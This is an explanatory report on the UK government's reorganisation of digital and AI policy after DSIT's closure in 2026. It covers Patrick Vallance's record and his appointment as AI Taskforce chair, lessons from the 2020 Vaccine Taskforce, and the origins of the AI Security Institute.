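GDS did well and then declined, all while it was in the Cabinet Office. It most likely declined because it lost a minister who was willing to fight other departments on its behalf, though the departure of its own leaders probably contributed. Dunlop is right to argue from this history that moving AI to the centre will not necessarily speed up adoption. But GDS's early years also show that a central team can get a lot done when it has strong political support.

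GDS's two years in DSIT are too short for a fair comparison, particularly as it spent at least one of them moving. By 2026, half a million people had the GOV.UK app on their phones, and more than 120 services used One Login, a shared sign-in system that GDS had begun work on while still in the Cabinet Office. The 2025 Spending Review also gave DSIT £1.2 billion for digital work across government. Yet the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, found that the government was spending £26 billion a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan.

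The MPs concluded in that report that the digital centre should have been in the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT. They did not recommend moving it back, because they thought another change at this stage of the parliament was unrealistic. Burnham moved the centre to DCMS seven weeks later.

It is hard to find much support for that choice in GDS's history. The peer who wrote in Computer Weekly argued that GDS got its authority from being close enough to the centre to impose standards on departments that would otherwise ignore them. ITPro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank* describes a Policy Exchange proposal to move GDS to DCMS, made when the Cabinet Office ran GDS and DCMS had just taken over data policy. But Policy Exchange wanted all digital work in one place because it thought dividing it between the two departments blurred accountability and slowed everything down,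 and the July changes divided AI and digital work between those same departments.

### The transfer up to December 2026

Baroness Smith had promised that the changes would take effect at once where possible, but for many staff this was not possible. In early August Onwurah wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh, asking them to say by 21 August whether the reported list of where teams would go was accurate, when each team would finish moving, and which minister would be responsible for what. She complained that the list "remains unconfirmed", which concerned "the thousands of civil servants affected" (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). DSIT had confirmed the list to Computer Weekly, but ministers had not confirmed it to her committee.

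Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* noted that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

Markson (2026) reported on 4 August, in *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession*, that Susannah Storey, the permanent secretary at DCMS, had taken over from Mian as head of the government's digital profession. She had run digital and media policy at DCMS until Sunak moved digital policy out of the department in 2023. Two interim directors general still ran GDS. The science committee had recommended in June that the government appoint a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary.

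BIST, which was responsible for most of DSIT's budget, also spent its first weeks under an interim head, Amanda Brooks. On 8 September the Cabinet Office, which had just taken on AI, announced that its permanent head, Cat Little, would move to BIST once the government had found her successor.

There was more continuity among ministers. The Institute for Government found that nearly all those at BIST had come from DSIT or the old business department, although it was unclear how they would divide the work.

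As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a date for completing the transfer. Parliament's scrutiny of digital government has continued without DSIT. The government's response to *Rewiring the state* was due on 20 July, the day Burnham took office, and by the autumn the committee was pursuing it with health ministers. Their letters, which UK Parliament's *Digital centre of government* (2025) lists up to 26 November, mostly concern the health service's data platform and its supplier, the American company Palantir. Onwurah had said she expected her committee to examine the closure's effects in the autumn, but it does not appear to have reported on them yet.

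## Patrick Vallance's path to the chair

Vallance is a doctor who spent most of his career in medical research. At University College London he was a professor of medicine, ran the Division of Medicine and studied diseases of the blood vessels, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. He joined the drug company GSK in May 2006, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Lord Patrick Vallance*. He was GSK's president of research and development from 2012 to 2017.

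Vallance became Government Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2018 and held the post for five years. The adviser makes sure ministers know the scientific evidence, but ministers take the decisions. Covid made him well known. The Cabinet Office now credits him with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, although the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it. He also tried to bring more scientists into the civil service. When he started, only 10% of recruits to its fast stream, the scheme for promising graduates, had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He pushed for a target of 50%, which the civil service had met by the time he gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

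### The 2023 review of digital regulation

Vallance set out his views on AI most fully in a review of how Britain regulates digital technologies, which the Treasury commissioned in late 2022. Two entrepreneurs, Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford, helped him. Clifford later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

In his *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), Vallance found more than ten regulators with digital technology in their remit, often with overlapping or contradictory duties. A company launching a satellite might need licences from two of them and an export licence. He also thought regulators had little to gain from approving something new. He recommended regulating loosely at first, letting companies experiment under supervision, and agreeing common rules with other countries once a technology had matured. He said Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the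 best places to start a company building general-purpose AI models.

HM Government (2023) replied the same month and accepted all nine recommendations, though what it promised to do was often more modest.

| Subject | Vallance's recommendation | The government's promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI testing | A sandbox run by several regulators, open within six months | Talk to regulators at once and give details later |
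| Copyright | A clear policy on AI, with text and data mining allowed for any purpose | A code of practice by summer 2023 |
| Public data | Easier access for industry and more sharing within the state | Explore opening a planned government data catalogue to outsiders |
| Self-driving vehicles | Bring forward a transport bill | Legislate when Parliament has time |
| Drones | An operating standard, public test sites and use as radio repeaters | Encourage the aviation regulator to adopt a standard within a year |
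| AI sold as a service | Clearer guidance on who is responsible for personal data | Leave it to the data protection regulator |
| Satellites | Vary operators' liability with the risk, by June 2023 | Consult in June, change the rules in early 2024 |
| Cyber-security | A legal defence for researchers who break into systems in the public interest | Consider the merits and risks |
| Timing | Avoid regulating new technologies too early | Agreed |

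A regulatory sandbox is a period in which companies can try a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. Vallance's first recommendation was to set one up by about September 2023. The Treasury later reported, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that the government had outlined four options for one. In 2024, the regulators opened a joint advice service instead. DSIT was still asking companies which rules held them back three years after the review, when its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, described its proposed AI Growth Lab, another sandbox scheme, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026).

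On copyright, Vallance recommended that AI developers be able to mine any publicly available text and images, with copyright law applying to what their models produced. The government accepted the recommendation but then promised a code under which developers could instead expect copyright owners to offer them licences on reasonable terms. Because owners can charge for licences, this would have left them with much of the control that Vallance had proposed to relax. AI companies and copyright owners could not agree on a code, and the government gave up on it in early 2024.

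The transport recommendation fared better, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. By February 2025 Vallance was himself reporting progress on the review, as a minister answering a written question. Parallel Parliament's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2025) records him as counting 11 recommendations, probably because the one on drones has three parts.

### Two years as science minister

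Starmer made Vallance a peer and science minister in July 2024, just after Labour won the election. Other junior ministers were responsible for AI, but Vallance often spoke for DSIT on the subject in the Lords. He took questions there on the AI Opportunities Action Plan (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and on recruiting AI specialists into the civil service (House of Lords, *Civil Service*, 2025). In January 2025, he defended the government on copyright, days after peers had voted through amendments on the issue (Parallel Parliament, *Creative Industries*, 2025).

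His views on regulation had changed little since 2023. He told the Commons committee in February 2025 that the government would regulate most AI according to its use, so the medicines regulator would oversee a medical tool. But for frontier models he promised legislation, which would also put AISI on a statutory footing. "If you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them," he said, but he thought that regulating too late was a problem too. In July 2025 the government was still preparing a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Britain still had no such law when he left office a year later.

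George Freeman, the former Conservative science minister, asked Vallance who in government "bangs the table" when departments do not do what they have agreed to. Vallance pointed to a Cabinet committee on science and technology that the Prime Minister chaired, and to the technology secretary's mandate to work across all departments. He evidently thought that persuading other departments required the Prime Minister's authority, and he now has direct access to the Prime Minister.

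He also described a small fund, worth £25 million in its first year, that started from problems rather than technologies. Officials asked the boards overseeing the government's main goals to name the three or four problems that most held them back. DSIT then brought together companies, charities and universities to work on each one. This helped because part of government had already said it wanted a solution and might buy it. The Taskforce could use the same method with hospitals or councils, though there is no sign yet that it has.

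Vallance did not control the hospitals. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained that hospitals were buying advanced tools while staff could not find a patient who had gone for a scan. Vallance agreed, and said that his own doctor's surgery offered good services through the health service's app but that someone he knew two streets away did not get them. He said that spreading what already worked was "very much outside my portfolio". Such work is now close to the centre of his portfolio, and he has less experience of it than of research.

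His largest project was to reform research funding. According to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026), he helped secure a record £86 billion for public research between 2026 and 2030, of which £38.6 billion goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). He divided most of UKRI's share into three "buckets": £14.5 billion for research that scientists choose for themselves, £8.3 billion for problems that matter to government and society, and £7.4 billion for helping companies innovate. He argued that a government short of money would be tempted to cut the first bucket, as he had seen companies do, and that a separate, visible budget would protect it.

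Many scientists thought the reform was a cut. Several research councils paused grants while they changed their systems, and one asked physicists and astronomers what deep reductions would do to their work. By the time the Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Vallance in March 2026, its members had received many worried letters. He told them that funding for scientists' own projects was rising from £737 million a year to £866 million, but admitted that "the comms have been terrible". He mostly meant UK Research and Innovation, which was carrying out the reform, though the policy was his. Like Vallance, the Taskforce will have to change organisations it does not run.

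### Resignation and return

Vallance announced his resignation on Monday 20 July, the day Burnham took office. He said he was leaving "for personal reasons" after nearly a decade in government, and that he would keep advising the new team "in a non-ministerial capacity". Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce* gives Wednesday 22 July as his last day as a minister. The Cabinet Office named him chair on Friday 24 July.

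UKTN's *Vallance appointed chair of new PM’s AI taskforce* and pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* note that Vallance resigned before the government announced DSIT's closure. He must have expected it, since the Financial Times had reported the plan three days earlier. But he did not give it as a reason for resigning, and there is no good evidence that he left in protest. He took another job from Burnham within the week, which suggests that he did not.

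He has not explained the personal reasons. It is also not known when Burnham offered him the chair, or whether Burnham considered anyone else. The promise to keep advising suggests they had at least discussed some role by the Monday. A chair usually works fewer hours than a minister and does not have to speak for the government in the Lords, so his reasons for leaving may not conflict with his return.

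Burnham said he chose Vallance for his expertise and "track record of delivery". Narayan also mentioned his experience in government. Neither cited any technical work on AI, and Vallance's background is in medicine, but a chair who has to deal with ministers and permanent secretaries may not need a technical background in AI.

Most public comment on Vallance that week praised his time as a minister. John Hardy, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Times Higher Education that researchers had been glad of a minister who knew their field and had "the ear of the PM". Richard Torbett, who heads the drug industry's trade association, called him a "tremendous science minister", though Torbett was hardly neutral, since his members had benefited from Vallance's support for their industry. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for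 computing, called him "an excellent mover and shaker".

Ben Johnson, the former DSIT adviser, told Times Higher Education that Burnham might scale back or scrap many of the policies Vallance had started. In August universities were still waiting for the government to name a new science minister. A Labour Party account on LinkedIn had announced Chris McDonald's appointment, but the government had not, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

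### Accountability and interests

At the hearing in February 2025, Freeman asked Vallance how MPs should hold him to account for the government's science plans. "You hold me to account by holding me to account," he replied. MPs can no longer do so in the same way, because Narayan and other ministers now answer for the Taskforce. A committee can still invite Vallance to give evidence, and he may speak for himself in the Lords as an ordinary peer.

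A similar arrangement frustrated peers in 2020, when they asked about Bingham's interests as chair of the Vaccine Taskforce. Lord Callanan, a business minister, replied that she had declared them and that officials had managed any conflicts. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer, then asked who else was on the taskforce, who had appointed them and why their names were not public (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

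The rules on interests change too. A minister must follow the Ministerial Code, and the government publishes a list of ministers' relevant interests. An appointed chair is normally subject to the conflict-of-interest policy of the department that hosts the unit. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, DSIT told a parliamentary committee that it had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings with him and was putting safeguards in place for each, and that he would have to follow the rules on jobs after government when he left. The Cabinet Office has presumably done something similar with Vallance, but it does not appear to have published the result. As a peer, Vallance must still list his financial interests in the Lords' public register.

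These rules came into question six weeks after Vallance's appointment, when Clifford took a senior job at the American AI company Anthropic and planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk science. Dame Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published, and asked what checks the government had made. Clifford resigned from the agency within days, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Nobody has made a comparable complaint about Vallance. But the government apparently accepted Clifford holding both jobs until an MP objected in public, so its private checks on a chair's interests are not enough.

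It is also unclear whether Vallance is paid, how many days a week he works and when his term ends. Ministers have disclosed such details about other appointees. Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025) records a minister confirming that Clifford's earlier post as AI adviser was unpaid, and in December 2025 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, gave Parliament the pay, hours and end date of each of the department's direct appointments. An MP could ask the Cabinet Office for an equivalent list.

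### The Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor

Vallance has to divide his time between chairing the Taskforce and chairing the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor. He had been the corridor's ministerial champion since January 2025, alongside his science post and, from that September, responsibility for nuclear energy. The two chairs may therefore be a lighter load than his previous roles, but the government has not said how much time he should spend on each.

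The corridor also covers the towns between the two cities, including Milton Keynes. Vallance told MPs that it needed transport, housing, research and investment to arrive together, and that he wanted to use it to show "how joined-up Government can work". Computer Weekly lists a new railway between the cities and an AI Growth Zone at Culham, near Oxford, among the investments he promoted as minister.

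In 2025 Steve Race, the Labour MP for Exeter, asked Vallance why the minister for the whole country's science should champion one of its richest areas, and compared this to "gilding a lily". Vallance answered that Britain would do itself "a massive disservice" by wasting the corridor's potential, and that he would support other regions too. He pointed to Silicon Valley, whose companies had put factories and jobs in other parts of the United States.

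Race's question is harder to answer now. Burnham wants AI to bring growth to "every postcode", and Vallance chairs the unit that is supposed to make this happen. If the Taskforce gets a say in where the government puts AI infrastructure, Vallance will also be the official advocate of one of the places competing for the infrastructure.

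## The Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as the model

Britain had two Covid taskforces with similar names, and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce has links to both. The Vaccine Taskforce, set up in the business department in April 2020, found and bought vaccines. The Covid-19 Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office, advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet committees on lockdowns and other pandemic policy, and tried to hold departments to one plan. Vallance founded the Vaccine Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, who now runs the AI Taskforce day to day, led the Covid-19 Taskforce's strategy team.

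People easily confuse the Vaccine Taskforce with the Covid-19 Taskforce. Computer Weekly reported Vallance's new job under a subheading about the "Covid-19 Taskforce", though the article was about the Vaccine Taskforce, the only one the Cabinet Office had named as a model. The choice makes sense, since the vaccines were a visible result, while few people could say which pandemic decisions the Covid-19 Taskforce had improved. But the AI Taskforce also sits in the Cabinet Office and has to work through other departments, so its daily work may come to resemble that of the Covid-19 Taskforce, Ilott's old unit, more than that of Vallance's.

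### Vallance's part and Bingham's

Vallance led the Vaccine Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office says, but only for about its first month. In its press release, the Cabinet Office also credited him with delivering the vaccination programme, which was the responsibility of the health department and the National Health Service (NHS).

Counsel at the public inquiry into the pandemic said the idea for the Vaccine Taskforce was Vallance's, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *17 January 2025* (2025). The idea followed an approach in late March 2020 from the head of the BioIndustry Association, which represents biotechnology companies. Bingham recalled in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) that Vallance wanted a team outside the health department to handle buying, developing and manufacturing vaccines. Alexandra Jones, then the business department's science director and now a director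 general at BIST, confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *20 January 2025* (2025) that she also had a significant role in creating the taskforce.

Jones's officials knew little about the drug industry, so Vallance set up and chaired a board of outside experts to advise them. It met by video every two weeks. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, officially launched the Taskforce on 17 April, with Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, leading it.

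One early member, who left after a single meeting because of a growing role in the Oxford vaccine, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that this first version "ran the risk of becoming a talking shop". Bingham, who sat on the advisory board, thought the country needed a full team of industry professionals inside government. She says Vallance agreed.

On 5 May Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked Kate Bingham on Boris Johnson's behalf to chair the taskforce. She accepted the next day, on conditions that included a direct line to the Prime Minister, a base in the business department with quick decision-making, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. Her letter of appointment largely reflected these conditions. She started on 16 May, unpaid, and stayed until December.

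Vallance proposed and founded the Taskforce, and Bingham turned it into the unit that people remember. But the outline terms for its largest order of 2020, 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, dated from April, before she took over. Vallance had also seen early that mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, might be the fastest to develop, although no regulator had yet approved one for any disease.

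### How the Taskforce worked

Johnson gave Bingham three objectives: vaccines for the UK, fair distribution around the world, and better preparation for the next pandemic. The first was the most urgent. In June she divided the objectives into seven goals, each with a page of measurable targets. One goal was to buy the rights to vaccines that could protect the people at highest risk by the first half of 2021.

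The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that Bingham reported to Johnson and was not accountable to the business or health departments (*Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines*, 2020). But by her own account she had little contact with him beyond occasional messages. She spoke most weekends to Sharma, who answered to Parliament for the Taskforce and its money. Reporting to the Prime Minister probably helped mostly because the rest of government knew about it.

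Nick Elliott, a director general who had come from military procurement, led the officials, while Bingham chose the specialists. When she arrived, officials had already handed the vaccine search to a management consultancy with no particular expertise in vaccines. She gave the job to her deputy, Clive Dix, instead. Dix had run two biotech companies, and he recruited people from the vaccine industry to help him. By December 2020 the Taskforce had about 202 full-time equivalent staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service. The department expected to spend £91 million on running it up to 2022-23.

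The case of Moderna shows the value of the specialists most clearly. The American company offered Britain early access to its vaccine in return for immediate payment in full. Dix's team doubted that Moderna could deliver much before mid-2021, and the Taskforce ordered only 7 million doses at first. The NHS began using the vaccine in April 2021.

The Taskforce followed the usual steps for approving spending, but unusually quickly. After Dix's team had assessed a vaccine and outlined a deal, commercial officials negotiated the contract while Elliott's staff wrote a business case, often more than 100 pages long. The department's permanent secretary had to approve it. Anything above £150 million then went to a panel of four ministers, one each from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The Treasury raised the department's spending limit for a single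 investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the department cut its own approval time from four weeks to seven to nine days.

This panel may have mattered more than the line to the Prime Minister, because the ministers most likely to block a contract sat on it. Once they had approved a contract, the Taskforce did not need to persuade anyone else.

The speed was useful in July 2020, when Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech warned that the Trump administration planned to requisition all their available vaccine. To secure its doses, Britain had to agree within 24 hours to cover the companies' legal liabilities. Officials had spent weeks estimating what this might cost, and they met the deadline.

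The Treasury took longer to approve the whole budget. Bingham and the National Audit Office say it approved the £5.2 billion business case in September 2020, though *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, which the government published after closing the unit, gives the date as July. Bingham complained about the delay but admitted that it did not hold up her work, because the Taskforce could negotiate before it had the money.

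### Why it bought seven vaccines

In the spring of 2020, companies and universities worldwide were working on about 190 possible vaccines. Experts told Bingham that a vaccine already in clinical trials had a 15% chance of working, and that one at an earlier stage had at most a 10% chance. The Taskforce first dropped those that could not enter trials that year, which left about 50. It cut the list to 23 by considering the immune response each might produce and whether the company could deliver, examined 12 closely, and made deals for seven.

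If each of the seven vaccines had a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would fail was 0.85 to the power of seven, or about 32%. The chance that at least one would work was therefore about 68%. With a 10% chance each, it would have been 52%.

The assumption that the vaccines fail independently matters a lot. Suppose all seven used the same untested technology, which had a 50% chance of being sound, and that each vaccine had a 30% chance of working if the technology was sound. Each vaccine would still have a 15% chance of working, but the chance that at least one worked would be only about 46%, and adding more vaccines of the same type could not raise it above 50%. The Taskforce therefore spread its purchases over four types.

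| Vaccine | Type | Outline deal in 2020 | Doses (millions) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 17 May | 100 | About half used in the UK, half donated |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 20 July | 40 | In use from December 2020; order later raised to 189 million |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 29 July | 60 | Order cut to 7.5 million |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 14 August | 30 | Order cut to 20 million, all donated |
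| Novavax | Protein | 14 August | 60 | Order cut to between 1 and 16 million |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 14 September | 60 | Contract cancelled in September 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 16 November | 17 | In use from April 2021; order later raised to 77 million |

By 8 December 2020 the government had signed binding contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator had approved anything, and only one of the five contracts promised a full refund if the vaccine failed. The National Audit Office noted that the Taskforce had not scored the candidate vaccines on a common scale, which made it harder to see why it had chosen one over another. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived and could not compare the different types of vaccine side by side.

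The British regulator eventually approved all seven. If the 15% estimate had been right and each vaccine's success independent of the others', the chance of this would have been less than one in 500,000. Dix's team may have chosen very well, but the experts had probably also been too pessimistic about this virus. Nobody could have known that in May 2020, so their error does not count against the strategy.

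### What it achieved

The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first dose six days later. By the end of October 2021, 85% of adults in England had received two doses, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. The programme had cost £5.6 billion by then, including £2.9 billion for the vaccines (Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*). Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England by March 2023.

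The Vaccine Taskforce was only one reason for the vaccine programme's success. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises it in particular, but also credits decades of earlier research, the regulator's new methods and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail. The NHS and Public Health England, then the public health agency, were already running 17 other vaccination programmes.

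The Taskforce did not give Public Health England or the NHS a regular senior seat until September 2020. In June, Public Health England complained that people with experience of giving vaccines were not always on the Taskforce's senior boards. The NHS said the Taskforce had consulted it regularly.

Bingham herself thinks the Taskforce fell short on its other two objectives. She calls its progress on international distribution "only modest", though the UK had delivered 84.4 million donated doses by June 2022. She also says it failed to leave the country with a permanent ability to develop and make vaccines.

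### The criticisms

Johnson's government appointed Bingham without an open competition. She had been at university with Johnson, and her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. Bingham says officials considered a list of names for the temporary, unpaid post and checked her interests thoroughly. She left two boards, and an investment trust that her firm managed stopped trading in vaccine companies. Her career in biotech makes it hard to argue that she was the wrong choice, but the process was still poor because a Prime Minister who appoints people this way may choose much worse next time.

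Critics also attacked the Taskforce for hiring a private communications firm, Admiral Associates, for about £670,000, according to newspapers. Bingham says that the Taskforce had to recruit hundreds of thousands of volunteers for clinical trials, that the department's press office lacked the skills to do this, and that civil servants handled the contract. More than 500,000 people had joined the register of volunteers by mid-2021, and nearly 50,000 of them took part in trials. They probably would not have heard of the register without some kind of campaign. Bingham had also planned to advertise, but the Cabinet Office blocked the spending even though it was in the approved business case.

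The most serious criticisms concern what happened after Bingham left. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he chaired the Taskforce from December 2020 to April 2021. Bingham says Dix resigned because he never had the authority or cooperation that she had, and that civil servants then removed the other industry experts. The Taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments in August 2021 and closed in September 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over vaccine buying as a permanent function, and the Office for Life Sciences took over manufacturing work.

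Before she left, Bingham and her colleagues wrote a paper recommending a permanent National Vaccines Agency. The business department would not publish the paper at the time because it did not want readers to mistake the recommendations for government policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published it.

Britain also lost some of the manufacturing capacity that the Taskforce had paid for. The government put a further £93 million into the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire in 2020, and another £48 million in 2021. The centre's board decided in April 2022 to sell it to Catalent, an American company, which paused work on the unfinished site that November. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites the centre as a failure, along with an attempt to get GSK to make Covid vaccines in Britain.

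The government replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, that other public bodies were taking on the Taskforce's responsibilities. It could have added that a buyer who expects most vaccines to fail will have far too many if they all succeed. This is a fair defence of cutting orders, but less so of the government's treatment of Valneva, which it accused of breaching the contract seven months before the regulator approved the company's vaccine. It does not explain why the government let go of the people who knew the companies. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK needs robust vaccine development sector to prepare for next pandemic* reports a later proposal for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce", which would have to rebuild much of what the original had.

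### Does the model suit AI?

Governments have copied the Vaccine Taskforce several times. *Mission Possible* (2023) observed that ministers had dismantled the original taskforce and then adopted it as a model for work on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. Sunak's government applied the model to AI that year. Bingham complains that many of the imitations share little with the original except the name. During the pandemic, the government's parallel effort to find Covid drugs was slower and more bureaucratic than the Vaccine Taskforce, according to a closing submission in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *31 January 2025* (2025).

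The Vaccine Taskforce sought one kind of product. A trial could show whether a vaccine worked, the regulator could approve it, and anyone could count the doses. The AI Taskforce is supposed to improve public services and economic growth, and no trial could show whether it has done either. Even a modest success is hard to measure. If an AI tool saves each doctor an hour a week, someone still has to find out how they used the hour and whether patients benefited.

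In 2020 the world had no Covid vaccine and almost every government wanted one, so a country that secured a supply had solved much of its problem. AI tools, by contrast, are already on sale. A hospital that does not use them may have old computers, records in several incompatible systems, or staff with no time for training, and buying more tools would fix none of these problems. The Vaccine Taskforce could also leave the vaccinating to the NHS, which already gave vaccines every winter and had to give far more of them, whereas the AI Taskforce has to get organisations to change how they work.

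The reasoning behind buying seven vaccines does not apply well to AI projects either. Buying seven made sense because Britain needed only one or two to succeed. AI projects in different services cannot replace each other, since a good hospital tool would not help the courts if their own project failed. The reasoning applies better within a single service, where several hospitals could each try a different tool for the same job and then all adopt the best.

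Money was also much easier to get in an emergency. In 2020 the business department estimated that its vaccine work would bring economic benefits of between £11 billion and £231 billion. Even the lowest figure was about twice the planned cost, though the range was too wide to be much use as an estimate. AI projects compete for ordinary budgets with spending on nurses and teachers, and delays to them get much less public attention.

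Bingham did not want to work in the Cabinet Office, and her account of it is mostly complaints. She says it demanded progress updates on spreadsheets twice a week and kept inviting her senior staff to meetings about the rollout before they had decided which vaccines to buy. The AI Taskforce is at the centre of government, so it will instead be asking other people for updates.

There is still a good case for using the model on narrower jobs. The AI Taskforce could pick one task that most hospitals share, such as writing up doctors' notes, and set a deadline for a certain number of hospitals to be using a tool for it. People who have built and sold such software could test the products, as Dix's team did with vaccines. One negotiator could then buy for everybody, on better terms than a single hospital would get. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments usually buy their own medicines,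 but they agreed to let the Vaccine Taskforce buy for the whole country, so joint buying can work even where the UK government has no power to require it. A small panel of ministers, including one from the Treasury, could approve the contract in days. Hospital managers should be on the board from the start, rather than after five months.

Britain was a small customer next to the United States or the European Union, so the Vaccine Taskforce attracted suppliers by offering not only money but also fast clinical trials in a country where everyone has an NHS number linked to electronic medical records. The NHS could be just as attractive to AI companies as a place to test their products, though patients may be less willing to help than they were in a pandemic.

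Vallance should know better than most what the model requires, because in April 2020 he chaired a group of advisers while officials from an existing department did the work. Within weeks he agreed that this arrangement was not enough. The AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced it, looks more like that first version than Bingham's. Vallance is chair again, most of the staff probably came from DSIT, and the government does not appear to have recruited an equivalent of Dix's team to choose AI tools for public services.

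## The Foundation Model Taskforce of 2023 and the AI Security Institute

Sunak's AI taskforce followed the Vaccine Taskforce model more closely than Burnham's has so far. His government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and announced its chair, Ian Hogarth, on 18 June. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the taskforce would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

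Like Kate Bingham, Hogarth was an investor who knew the industry. He had founded Songkick, a concert alert company, and Plural, a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He also had money in AI companies. In the press release announcing his appointment, the government said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

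His £100 million was far less than the £5.2 billion for vaccines, but he had nothing to buy in bulk and mainly had to pay for researchers and computing.

### From taskforce to institute

Hogarth had to start by hiring because, by his own account, DSIT employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. Over the summer he recruited Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, as research director, and Ollie Ilott came from No.10 to run the unit. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

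The Foundation Model Taskforce was set up both to research AI safety and to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and help the country benefit from the technology. Sunak talked about growth and public services when he announced Hogarth's appointment. But Hogarth's only deadline was the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was to host later that year. AI companies had also promised his unit early or priority access to their models for safety research.

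Safety soon became the unit's main focus. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. At a UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair asked about the government's "pivot away and shift in emphasis" since its White Paper on AI policy that March.

Representatives of 28 countries attended the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sunak used it to launch the AI Safety Institute, which would test new types of AI before and after their release, as a speaker recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The institute was the Foundation Model Taskforce made permanent, and Hogarth remained its chair. It inherited only the taskforce's safety work, although DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* opens with what AI could do for growth, health and public services. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening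 the British AI industry, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce now has roughly that part of the original job.

Dropping it was probably good for Hogarth's unit. Bingham's team had focused on one kind of product, and the unit could now focus similarly on what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. Researchers can study both with experiments. They also needed only a few companies to give them access, and didn't have to persuade hospitals or councils to work differently.

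In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Dame Chi Onwurah's committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, paid more attention to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems could threaten national security because they are vulnerable to hacking.

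AISI moved closer to the security services in autumn 2025, when Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at GCHQ, became its interim head, replacing Ilott. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Henry de Zoete has since taken over as director.

By the usual standards for taskforces, Hogarth's did well. It had no measurable target, but it became a permanent body within five months. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

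### Was July 2026 the first time?

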